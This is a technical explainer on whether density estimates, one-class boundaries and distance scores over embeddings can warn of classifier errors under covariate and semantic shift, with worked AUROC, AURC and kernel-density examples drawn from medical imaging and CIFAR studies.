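# Density estimates, one-class classifiers and proxy models as warnings of classifier error

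## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually build one by machine learning: they show a model many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained classifier then returns a class for any input, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. To get a warning in such cases from something other than the classifier's own output, engineers can estimate how densely the training examples surround the new input, fit a boundary around the training examples and check whether the input falls inside it, or run auxiliary models on the same input. Density estimates and boundaries measure how unfamiliar an input is, but people who rely on the classifier usually want to know whether its answer is wrong.

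A classifier that identifies types of white blood cell in photographs of blood smears can become much less accurate when a hospital uses a different scanner from the one that produced the training images. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, built classifiers of this kind and tested them on three public image collections from other equipment. The classifiers' macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every cell type equal weight and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.98 and 0.997 on the original equipment and fell by 34 to 72 per cent on the other equipment.

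The training distribution is whatever produced the training images: one scanner, one staining procedure, one mix of patients and cell types. An image from the second hospital comes from a different distribution, so it is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Researchers usually compare such images by their embeddings rather than their pixels. An embedding is a vector of numbers that represents the image, taken from a layer of a neural network or from a method of dimension reduction. Images that the network processes in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. Sharma and Tapadiva took 15 existing networks, left them unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their embeddings. The main measurable effect of the new equipment was a shift in the average value of the embedding's coordinates.

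A typical classifier ends by giving each class a raw score, z, and using the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three cell types become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the largest of these is the softmax confidence. Because the exponential grows fast, raising the top score from 4 to 6 would raise the confidence to 0.98. The probabilities cover only the known classes, so the softmax function assigns none to "something else". In the blood-cell experiments, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.004 on the original equipment and 0.35 on the other equipment, and most of that gap was overconfidence.

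### Four combinations

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) both separate two questions that researchers often merge: whether the input is unlike the training data, and whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The first depends on the input and the training data, while the second also depends on the classifier, so two classifiers trained on the same images can differ on it. Sharma and Tapadiva found such a difference on images from unfamiliar equipment. Classifiers built on two versions of DinoBloom, an embedding network for blood cells, recognised only 16 to 20 per cent of lymphocytes and mistook others for neutrophils, a different cell type. A classifier built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, recognised 82 per cent. However,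 DinoBloom's developers had trained the embedding on all three outside collections, so those images were new only to the classifier built on it.

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier's answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. When the classifier correctly labels a neutrophil from the first hospital's scanner, the input is familiar and the answer is right. When a DinoBloom-based classifier mistakes a lymphocyte from another scanner for a neutrophil, the input is unfamiliar and the answer is wrong. If every input fell into one of these two groups, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would also detect errors.

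A classifier can also get familiar inputs wrong. In an extreme case, Guérin and colleagues found that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. The distance from each of these images to the nearest training image is zero, but many of them sat apart from the rest of their class in a two-dimensional map of the embedding, so a measure of density might still pick some of them out. Classifiers can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. When the same researchers altered the brightness of the CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of 2, accuracy dropped from 93.7 per cent but was still 80.4 per cent.

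A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs discards correct answers when the input is unfamiliar, which makes the system less useful. It also lets wrong answers through when the input is familiar, which makes the system less safe.

An experiment on real hospital data shows how often a classifier can be right or wrong on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Camelyon17, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), contains small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a classifier trained on three of the hospitals. Its accuracy on new patches from those three was 96.6 per cent, so it got roughly 1,140 of 33,560 familiar patches wrong. At the two unseen hospitals its accuracy was 78.7 and 67.3 per cent. A detector that flagged every patch from an unseen hospital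 would have identified the unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but most of the patches it flagged would have been classified correctly. Some of those correct answers are luck, since guessing gets about half of a balanced two-class task right.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

How often unfamiliar inputs get wrong answers depends on what has changed. Covariate shift changes which inputs occur but not the correct label for each input. If X is the input and Y is its correct label, P(X) differs between training and use but P(Y | X) does not. The standard medical example is a change of scanner, and *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also lists changes in image quality, imaging view and patient group. In semantic shift, inputs belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained on, such as a malaria parasite given to a classifier of white blood cells. Jaeger and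 colleagues call this "new-class shift", while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and label.

Under semantic shift, the classifier's answer to an unfamiliar input is always wrong, because the correct label is not among those it can return. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction on such inputs.

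Under covariate shift the correct label is still available, and the answer changes only if the shift carries the embedding across the boundary between classes. For example, a flat map of the embedding might have lymphocytes on the left, neutrophils on the right and a vertical boundary between them. A scanner that moves every point upward would make all the cells unfamiliar without changing any answers, but a shift to the right would push some lymphocytes over the boundary, and they would be classified as neutrophils.

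The effects of moving a classifier to a new site range between these extremes. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes one classifier whose accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent at other hospitals. Another kept its sensitivity in a group of older trauma patients, but its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94 to 70 per cent. The cleanest test is to digitise the same specimen twice, so that the correct answer cannot change. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of this kind on tissue slides, in which the models separated the classes largely as well across scanners but the reliability of their predicted probabilities shifted.

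Covariate shift also varies in degree, which makes "out-of-distribution" hard to define. In the brightness experiment, accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 as the brightness change grew stronger, and Guérin and colleagues point out that no particular step marks where the images leave the training distribution. Detectors intended for new classes also tend to confuse the two shifts. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading methods of the time relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily reject altered images of classes the model knew.

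Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They knew which images came from outside, so they simulated its decisions for 27 sets of outside images and two network designs. With new classes, every answer the detector rejected was wrong, but in the median experiment it still missed more than 7 per cent of all errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. With covariate shift, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

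### Measuring a warning

A warning system gives each input a score and raises an alarm beyond some threshold. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result depends on what counts as positive. Take eight blood cells with invented confidences, four from the old scanner and four from the new one:

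| Cell | Scanner | Softmax confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 0.99 | right |
| B | new | 0.97 | right |
| C | old | 0.95 | right |
| D | new | 0.91 | wrong |
| E | old | 0.88 | right |
| F | new | 0.80 | right |
| G | old | 0.66 | wrong |
| H | new | 0.55 | wrong |

Errors are the positive cases here, and low confidence is the warning. Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the five right ones gives 15 pairs. G and H each have lower confidence than all five right answers, so ten pairs are in the correct order. D has lower confidence than A, B and C but higher than E and F, which adds three. The AUROC for errors is therefore 13/15, or 0.87.

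If the cells from the new scanner are the positive cases instead, there are 16 pairs. B, D, F and H have lower confidence than one, two, three and four of the old-scanner cells respectively, so the score ranks 10 of the 16 pairs correctly, or 0.63. On the same cells, the score is good at detecting errors but poor at detecting the new scanner. A perfect detector of the new scanner would flag B, D, F and H, which would catch two of the three errors, miss the third (G) and discard two right answers.

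Researchers plot a risk-coverage curve to show how often the accepted answers are wrong, which the AUROC does not measure. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose the laboratory accepts the six most confident answers, A to F, and passes G and H to a technician. Coverage is 6/8, or 0.75. One of the six accepted answers is wrong, so the risk is 1/6, or 0.17, compared with 3/8, or 0.38, if the laboratory accepts all eight.

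The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the average of the risks at coverages of 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. For the eight cells, the risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7 and 3/8, which average 0.16. A score that put all three errors last would achieve the lowest possible AURC for three errors in eight, 0.10. Details of the calculation vary between publications, and Jaeger and colleagues report their values multiplied by 1,000.

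AURC therefore mixes how often the classifier errs with how well the score sorts its errors. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it because of this mixing. Some methods of scoring confidence change how the classifier trains, and they argue that a method should get no credit for detecting errors it caused. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that risk is unsuitable for averaging over thresholds, and that subtracting the best possible value (0.16 minus 0.10 here) does not fully remove the influence of the classifier's accuracy. The mixing matters much less when the classifier stays fixed and only the score changes, as with a detector added from outside.

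### The softmax baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defined error detection and OOD detection together, in what became their standard form. It proposed softmax confidence as a score for both, with low values as the warning. The score requires no extra model or training. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier erred on about 5 per cent of test images, the score had an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting errors and 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes.

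In the same experiments, confidence was useful for ranking answers but misleading as an estimate of the chance that an answer was right. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80 per cent, and a classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91 per cent on random noise. A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over thresholds. For CIFAR-10 errors it was 0.43.

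In Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiment, a network that labelled short frames of speech made errors on 29.69 per cent of clean frames and 30.43 per cent of frames with added background noise. Softmax confidence was a mediocre detector of the unfamiliar audio, with an average AUROC of 0.80 over eight kinds of noise and a set of Chinese recordings. An additional module, trained on other kinds of distortion, reached 0.97. But the module would have been nearly useless as a warning of error on the noisy recordings, because the network was hardly more likely to mislabel flagged frames than the rest.

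*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) calls softmax confidence the standard baseline, and several groups have compared distance scores with it directly. Li, Sha and colleagues report in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) that most research still treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers as separate tasks, and this can change which classifier looks better. They trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, a technique that pastes parts of training images together. The CutMix network was better at recognising handwritten digits as foreign but worse at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

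Li and colleagues propose asking first whether the input is OOD and then, if it is not, whether to trust the label. Their version of AURC counts every accepted OOD input as an error. That is correct when a photograph classifier is shown handwritten digits, because it has no class for them. But with the second hospital's blood cells, this measure would count a correctly labelled neutrophil as an error.

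## The argument from distance to error

People who treat a distance score as a warning of error usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Training data constrain a classifier's answers only in the regions where the data lie.
2. A score can measure how far a new input is from those regions.
3. Where the data do not constrain the answers, the answers are wrong more often.

If these premises are true, a classifier is more likely to be wrong on inputs far from its training data, and a system could avoid errors by declining to classify those inputs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues call this novelty rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). The conclusion is about how often errors occur, so a few correct answers on far inputs do not refute it. But each premise needs a qualification, and these qualifications determine how useful a distance score is.

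### Answers where there are no data

Training checks a model's answers only at the training examples. Elsewhere, any limit on the error has to come from an assumption about how quickly the model and the truth can change between one input and the next. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) works this out for regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. In the simplest case, moving an input by a distance r changes the model's output by at most a constant times r, and the true value by at most another constant times r. Let L be the sum of the two constants. Take a new input x and its k nearest training examples, the farthest of which is at distance R. The model has some error at each of these neighbours, and between a neighbour and x that error can change by at most L × R. Squaring and averaging over the neighbours gives

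(error at x)² ≤ 2T + 2L²R²,

where T is the average squared error at the neighbours. With T = 0.01 and L = 2, the limit is 0.10 when R is 0.1 and 8.02 when R is 1. The limit therefore grows with distance, as the argument requires. However, it is only an upper limit, and the model may still be exactly right at R = 1.

Without smoothness, training data may carry no information about a distant input. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example is at 0, where the labels are coin flips. At 1 the label always equals a hidden bit, set in advance by a separate coin flip. Examples at 0 give no information about this bit, however many there are, but one labelled example at 1 reveals it. If a small share η of the training examples instead falls at 1, the training set needs roughly 1/η examples before it helps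 much.

Real classifiers usually fall between these cases, because the same weights process familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Yet their CIFAR-10 classifier was right on the great majority of its test images. The training data therefore constrain the classifier's answers outside the region they occupy, and how far outside depends on the classifier and the direction the input has moved in.

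### Density and the choice of coordinates

Suppose a laboratory records the brightness of each image as a number x between 0 and 1, and the training images have density 2x, so bright images are more common than dark ones. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a detector that flags low density would flag an image with brightness 0.1 before one with brightness 0.9.

Now suppose the laboratory stores z = x⁴ instead. This loses no information, since anyone can recover x from z. But the new scale squeezes dark values together and spreads bright ones apart, so the density has to change for each group of images to keep its total probability. The new density is the old density, 2x, divided by the rate at which z grows with x, 4x³, which gives 1/(2x²). That is 50 for the dark image and 0.62 for the bright one, so the detector now flags the bright image first. If the laboratory stored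 x² instead, the density would be 1 everywhere and no image would stand out.

Changing the scale does not affect the classifier's errors. A classifier that answers "bright" when x exceeds 0.5 can instead answer "bright" when z exceeds 0.0625, and it will give every image the same answer as before. Density therefore depends partly on the scale used to describe the images, while the correctness of an answer does not. Distances between neighbours have the same weakness, because the new scale stretches some and shrinks others.

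Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this can happen with almost any distribution. For a density that is positive everywhere on a convex region, they show how to stretch a single coordinate so that the new density equals any chosen continuous score that stays above some positive number. Their proof assumes that the density is known exactly, so better estimation does not help. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of a typical point and an unusual one while leaving the distribution as a whole the same, so fixing its overall shape does not help either. The problem remains in a low-dimensional embedding that contains only task-relevant information.

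The theorem proves that misleading coordinates exist. It does not show that the embeddings engineers use are misleading, and Le Lan and Dinh say that people rarely design input features to obstruct density methods. But the result does rule out treating low density as evidence of error without some further reason to trust the embedding. This applies to every density estimator, including kernel density estimation, which averages small bumps placed on the training points.

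Dividing the training density by a second density avoids the objection, because a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios, but the ratios require a guess about how unusual inputs are distributed.

A density ratio also appears when a system has to decide when to abstain. Suppose the classifier's average cost per answer is at most 1 on the training distribution, and nobody knows which inputs account for that cost. In the worst case, all of it falls on inputs that are much more common in use than in training. To keep the expected cost of its answers below d even then, the system should answer an input x with probability at most

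d × p_train(x) / p_use(x),

or always, if this number exceeds 1. Here p_train and p_use are the probabilities of x in training and in use. If a type of image makes up 1 per cent of the training data and 10 per cent of the images in use, and d is 2, the system should answer it one time in five. It should never answer a type that has probability zero in training.

This rule gives a good reason to abstain on unfamiliar inputs without assuming that the classifier usually gets them wrong. It guards against the worst possible pattern of errors, so it can cause many unnecessary abstentions when the actual pattern is milder. For example, if every input included a timestamp, every new input would have a later timestamp than any training example, and the system would abstain on nearly everything, even though the date might be irrelevant to the correct label.

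### Far inputs that keep the relevant features

A timestamp is an extreme example of a feature that makes an input unfamiliar but does not affect the answer. Most classifiers allow many such features. In a typical network, the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, plus a constant. The answer depends only on the differences between these scores. With ten classes, nine differences determine all the others, so at most nine directions in the embedding affect the answer. If the embedding has 512 coordinates, an input's embedding can move any distance along the remaining 503 or more directions without changing the predicted class or its softmax confidence. A distance score that weights all directions equally would rise without limit, as it would for the scanner that moved every blood cell upward on the map.

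Earlier layers can also remove a change before it reaches the embedding. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses networks whose embeddings respond almost only to the directions that separate the training classes. A shift at right angles to those directions would increase the distance between raw images but barely change the distance between embeddings. The small embedding distance is the better guide to error when an image from a new scanner is classified correctly, but it may not be when the image shows an object of an unknown class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that a classifier's features reveal only whether an input produces an unusual representation.

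Changes in how medical scans are acquired can differ greatly in their effect on a model's performance. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested several such changes between hospitals on models that predict patients' survival from scans. Three lowered the measured performance by 0.040 to 0.061, but a change in slice thickness lowered it by only 0.001. The task was survival prediction, not classification, but the slice-thickness result is a clear example of a real shift that barely affected the quality of a model's predictions.

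Error rates differ greatly between kinds of shift, but a distance score usually cannot be used to distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that several detectors gave to different kinds of unfamiliar images, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but the scores for the different kinds of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. Models that predicted the kind from the score were much less accurate.

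### Overlapping classes and scarce data

In Young's two-input example, a classifier has no information about the label at input 1, so it is wrong there half the time, averaged over the two values of the hidden bit. It is also wrong half the time at input 0, even with unlimited data, because the labels there are coin flips. A distance score would separate the two inputs perfectly but would not help find errors, because the error rate is the same at both.

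The errors at 0 and at 1 have different causes. Consider a task with two classes, and let m be the probability of the more common label for inputs like x. The best possible classifier always gives that label and is wrong with probability 1 − m. Any other classifier has some probability q of giving the less common label instead, and its total chance of error is

(1 − m) + (2m − 1) × q.

The term 1 − m comes from the overlap between the classes, and no classifier can avoid it. It depends on how the labels are distributed at x, not on how many training examples lie nearby. Scarce data can only increase q. The table gives the chance of error for a classifier that takes a majority vote among the n training labels nearest to x, if those neighbours have the same m as x. It covers a clear region, where m is 95 per cent, and an ambiguous one, where m is 60 per cent.

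| Training labels nearby | Error in the clear region | Error in the ambiguous region |
|---|---|---|
| none (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 48% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 47% |
| unlimited | 5% | 40% |

Within each region, more data means fewer errors, as the argument from distance predicts. But the prediction can fail badly between regions, because even with unlimited data the classifier is wrong about four times as often in the ambiguous region as in the clear region with a single example. If most of the training data were in the ambiguous region, a density score would wrongly rate that region as the less error-prone of the two.

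Researchers usually call uncertainty from overlapping classes aleatoric and uncertainty from scarce data epistemic. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately on a set of handwritten digits that included ambiguous ones, which could reasonably have more than one label. They estimated density by fitting one bell-shaped distribution per class to the embeddings. They measured class overlap with softmax entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. As they trained on more of the data, the density rose while the entropy stayed about the same. With a suitably constrained network, the density also separated the digits from pictures of clothing, but it did not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones, because both were common in the training data. A detector based on density would therefore accept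 the ambiguous digits, on which even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.

Hendrickx and colleagues similarly distinguish novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection. In ambiguity rejection, a model abstains because it cannot recover the relation between input and label in a region. They include errors that occur because the model is too simple for the task, rather than because of overlap or scarcity. For example, a model that can draw only straight boundaries will misclassify inputs near a curved boundary between two classes, even with unlimited data. They add that a rejector that works separately from the classifier typically handles only novelty, because it can only compare the input with the training data.

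*Position* (2025), in a discussion of uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that the errors of a too-simple model count as avoidable only if one is allowed to change the model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) considers the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too coarse and warns against assuming that a measure of uncertainty also measures performance. These disputes do not affect the case against density, which requires only that some errors do not become rarer as data accumulate around them.

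### A direct test of density

Only experiments can show how much these exceptions matter on ordinary images. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) derives a link between density and error and then tests it. The networks it uses are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. For any image, each unit in the network's last ReLU layer is either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). The pattern of on and off units identifies which piece of the network's function handles the image, and two patterns are close if they differ in few units.

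Most test images produce patterns that no training image produced, so counting training images with exactly the same pattern would be useless. Ji and colleagues instead give each pattern h a density P(h), a count of all N training images in which images with closer patterns weigh more. They scale the densities to sum to 1 over all patterns. They also compute a smoothed training error for h, which averages the network's mistakes on training images with the same kind of weighting. Their theorem states that, with probability greater than 1 − δ,

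expected smoothed error at h ≤ smoothed training error at h + (1/P(h)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

The last term grows as the density falls, as the argument from distance requires. But the bound is a very weak guarantee. With the 42,500 training images used in the experiments and δ = 0.001, the square root is about 0.0095, so the last term exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, for any pattern whose density is below 0.0095. Because the densities sum to 1, at most 105 of the 2^M possible patterns for a layer of M units can reach that level. The theorem also assumes that new samples come from the same distribution within each region, so it does not cover a change of scanner. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and use it only to rank images.

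The bound ranked images well in tests of two network designs, VGG16 and ResNet50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The tests rejected the images with the highest bounds, using many thresholds. On familiar test images, the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged over thresholds, rose from 70–73 per cent to 90–92 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 91–92 per cent to 98–99 per cent on CIFAR-10. These averages include strict thresholds that accept few images, so a system that had to answer most of its inputs would gain less.

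It is unclear how much of this gain came from density, because the bound also includes the network's mistakes on similar training images, which a pure distance score ignores. A separate model that estimated only the density of images predicted errors far less well than the bound, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.63 compared with 0.83 to 0.91. Distance to the nearest cluster of training embeddings had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.90.

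Softmax entropy, which needs no training data at the time of use, did about as well as the bound, with an AUROC for errors between 0.86 and 0.91. It was clearly better for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 (0.86 against 0.83) and slightly worse for VGG16 on the same images. So density helps predict errors on familiar images, but in this experiment the classifier's own output provided most of the same information.

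### What a perfect detector would achieve

Suppose a detector always correctly identifies whether an input comes from the training distribution. How well it predicts errors then depends only on the share of shifted inputs and the classifier's accuracy for shifted and for unshifted inputs.

Suppose a classifier is right on 95 per cent of familiar inputs and 70 per cent of shifted ones. It makes 40 errors on 800 familiar inputs and 60 on 200 shifted ones. A detector that flags exactly those 200 shifted inputs catches 60 of the 100 errors, or 60 per cent. Only 30 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong, so discarding them all also discards 140 correct answers.

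Because the detector gives only two scores, many pairs of a wrong and a right answer are tied. Counting each tie as half a correctly ordered pair gives

AUROC = (1 + share of errors flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2.

The detector flags 60 per cent of the errors and 15.6 per cent of the right answers (140 of 900), which gives (1 + 0.6 − 0.156)/2 = 0.72. The table shows the effect of changing only the accuracy on shifted inputs.

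| Accuracy on shifted inputs | Total errors | Errors caught | Flags that are errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (unknown classes) | 240 | 83% | 100% | 0.92 |
| 70% | 100 | 60% | 30% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 50 | 20% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 98% | 44 | 9% | 2% | 0.44 |

When the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, the detector does no better than flagging a fifth of the inputs at random. If the shifted inputs happen to be easier, it does worse than chance. More generally, if s is the share of shifted inputs, a and b are the error rates on familiar and shifted inputs, and e is the overall error rate, then

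AUROC = 0.5 + s(1 − s)(b − a) / (2e(1 − e)).

The sign of b − a determines whether errors are more or less likely on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In Camelyon17, the error rate was 3.4 per cent at the training hospitals and 32.7 per cent at the less accurately classified of the two unseen hospitals. If a fifth of the patches came from that unseen hospital, a detector that flagged all of those patches and no others would catch 71 per cent of the errors, and about a third of the patches it flagged would be errors.

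A graded distance score can do better than this perfect detector because it can also rank inputs within each group. If the classifier got the 60 most distant of the 200 shifted inputs wrong, the score would rank them ahead of the other 140. But a score that better separates familiar from shifted inputs won't necessarily rank errors better within each group. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in 54 settings, and how the detectors compared depended on whether they measured the detection of unfamiliar inputs or of errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set alarm thresholds, therefore counts a detector as good only if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from.

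*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) uses decision theory to reach a similar conclusion about systems that must avoid both misclassifying familiar inputs and accepting foreign ones. It proves that the best strategy must balance detecting errors against separating familiar from foreign inputs, whereas existing detectors output a single score. To strike that balance under covariate shift, an engineer needs to know how often the classifier is wrong on shifted inputs, which requires correct labels for at least some of them.

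## Density estimates over low-dimensional embeddings

Kernel density estimation (KDE) averages small bumps, called kernels, placed on the training points. The average forms a smooth curve that is high where the points are crowded and low where they are sparse. For n training points x₁ to xₙ on a line, the estimated density at a new point x is

f(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + ... + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (n × h).

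K is the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. A common choice for K is the Gaussian bell curve, exp(−u²/2)/√(2π).

Suppose the training points are 0, 1 and 2 and the bandwidth is 0.5. A new point at 1.5 is one bandwidth away from the training points at 1 and 2, and three bandwidths from the one at 0. The three bumps contribute 0.242, 0.242 and 0.004. Their sum is 0.488, and dividing by n × h, which is 1.5, gives a density of 0.326. A new point at 4 is at least four bandwidths from every training point, so its density is only 0.00009. The negative logarithm of the density serves as a distance score, which is 1.1 for the point at 1.5 and 9.3 for the point at 4.

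### Choosing the bandwidth

The same three training points give very different densities at other bandwidths:

| Bandwidth | Density at 1.5 | Density at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.071 |

At a bandwidth of 2 the bumps merge, and the point at 4 has 40 per cent of the density of the point at 1.5. At 0.1 the density is close to zero even between two neighbouring training points, so a detector might flag 1.5 as unfamiliar. With more data, the bandwidth also affects which inputs rank as least familiar. An input right beside one stray training example has a higher density than an input at a moderate distance from a large cluster if the kernel is narrow, but a lower density if the kernel is wide.

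The usual way to choose a bandwidth is to leave out some training points, estimate the density from the rest, and pick the bandwidth that gives the omitted points the highest density. For training points 0, 1 and 2, leaving out each in turn and multiplying the three resulting densities gives 0.0003 for a bandwidth of 0.5, 0.0053 for 1 and 0.0039 for 2, so 1 is the best of the three. Faster methods calculate a bandwidth from the spread of the data or the typical distance between neighbours. None of these methods uses the classifier's predictions, so a bandwidth that describes the training inputs well may not be the best for finding errors.

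### Why extra dimensions make density harder to estimate

KDE needs training points close to the new input, and these become scarce as the number of coordinates grows. If the data are spread evenly along a line of length 1, an interval of length 0.01 contains 1 per cent of them. If they are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube needs sides of length 0.63 to contain 1 per cent, so most of the points in it are not close to its centre. For a smooth density and the best possible bandwidth, reducing the average squared error of the estimate tenfold takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and about 3,200 times as much in ten.

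With hundreds of dimensions, one training point can determine nearly the whole density estimate. For example, if embeddings have 768 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random embeddings is about 39, give or take 1. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, a training point at distance 39 contributes about 10^17 times as much as one at distance 40, so the nearest point outweighs all the others. The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

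### Reducing the number of dimensions

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. Inception-ResNet-v2, an image classifier that takes photographs of this size, reduces them to 1,536 in its last embedding. A late layer is convenient to use because the classifier computes it for every input anyway, but by that layer the network may already have removed the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

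The classifier's raw class scores are an even smaller representation, with one number per class. Singh and Principe (2021), in *A Kernel Framework to Quantify a Model's Local Predictive Uncertainty*, place a Gaussian on each training input's raw scores and measure how the resulting density changes around a new input's scores. They designed the method for covariate shift and report that it detected errors on artificially corrupted benchmark data more precisely than existing methods. But any density fitted to these scores will be high for an unfamiliar input that happens to produce scores typical of the training data.

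Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training data vary most and keeps only the first few. To place a new input, PCA subtracts the training average and projects the result onto these directions. The projection discards all variation in the other directions, so it can hide an outlier. For example, if two measurements always rise and fall together around zero, the training points lie along a diagonal line, and the first component follows that line. A new point at (3, −3) is far from the line, but its projection onto the first component is 0, in the middle of the training data. Engineers can catch such points by also measuring how much the projection discards, which here is a distance of 4.2.

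An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input into a few numbers, which serve as the embedding, and to rebuild the input from them. Unlike PCA, it can follow curved patterns in the data. It discards whatever contributes little to the rebuilding. The compressing half of the network embeds new inputs. Training doesn't determine where an unfamiliar input should go, so it may land among the training points, although a poor reconstruction can still show that it is unfamiliar.

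UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each training point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a map, often in two dimensions, so that linked points are close together and unlinked points are farther apart. It preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. UMAP measures the strength of each link relative to the distances between the point and its neighbours, so if all those distances were ten times as long, the links would be just as strong. Sparse regions therefore do not spread out across the map, but a KDE fitted to the map cannot recover the differences in density that this rescaling removed.

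A second problem is that UMAP can place a new input in a dense part of the map even if the input is unlike anything in the training set. The standard software finds the input's nearest training points, however distant, starts the input at a weighted average of their positions on the map, and then adjusts it while the training points stay fixed. The gaps between clusters also depend on the settings and the random starting positions. It is safer to use the map for inspecting the data and to compute distances in the original embedding.

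### Nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and mixtures

Several other scores measure much the same thing as a KDE. The simplest is the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest training point. With training points at 0, 1 and 2 and k = 2, this distance is 0.5 for a new point at 1.5 and 3 for one at 4. Dividing k by the product of n and the volume of a ball with this radius gives a density estimate. The estimate falls as the distance grows, so both scores rank inputs from most to least familiar in the same order. This method has no bandwidth to choose, but k has a similar role. With k = 1, a single stray training example nearby can make an input look familiar.

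Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding z is from the average training embedding μ, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

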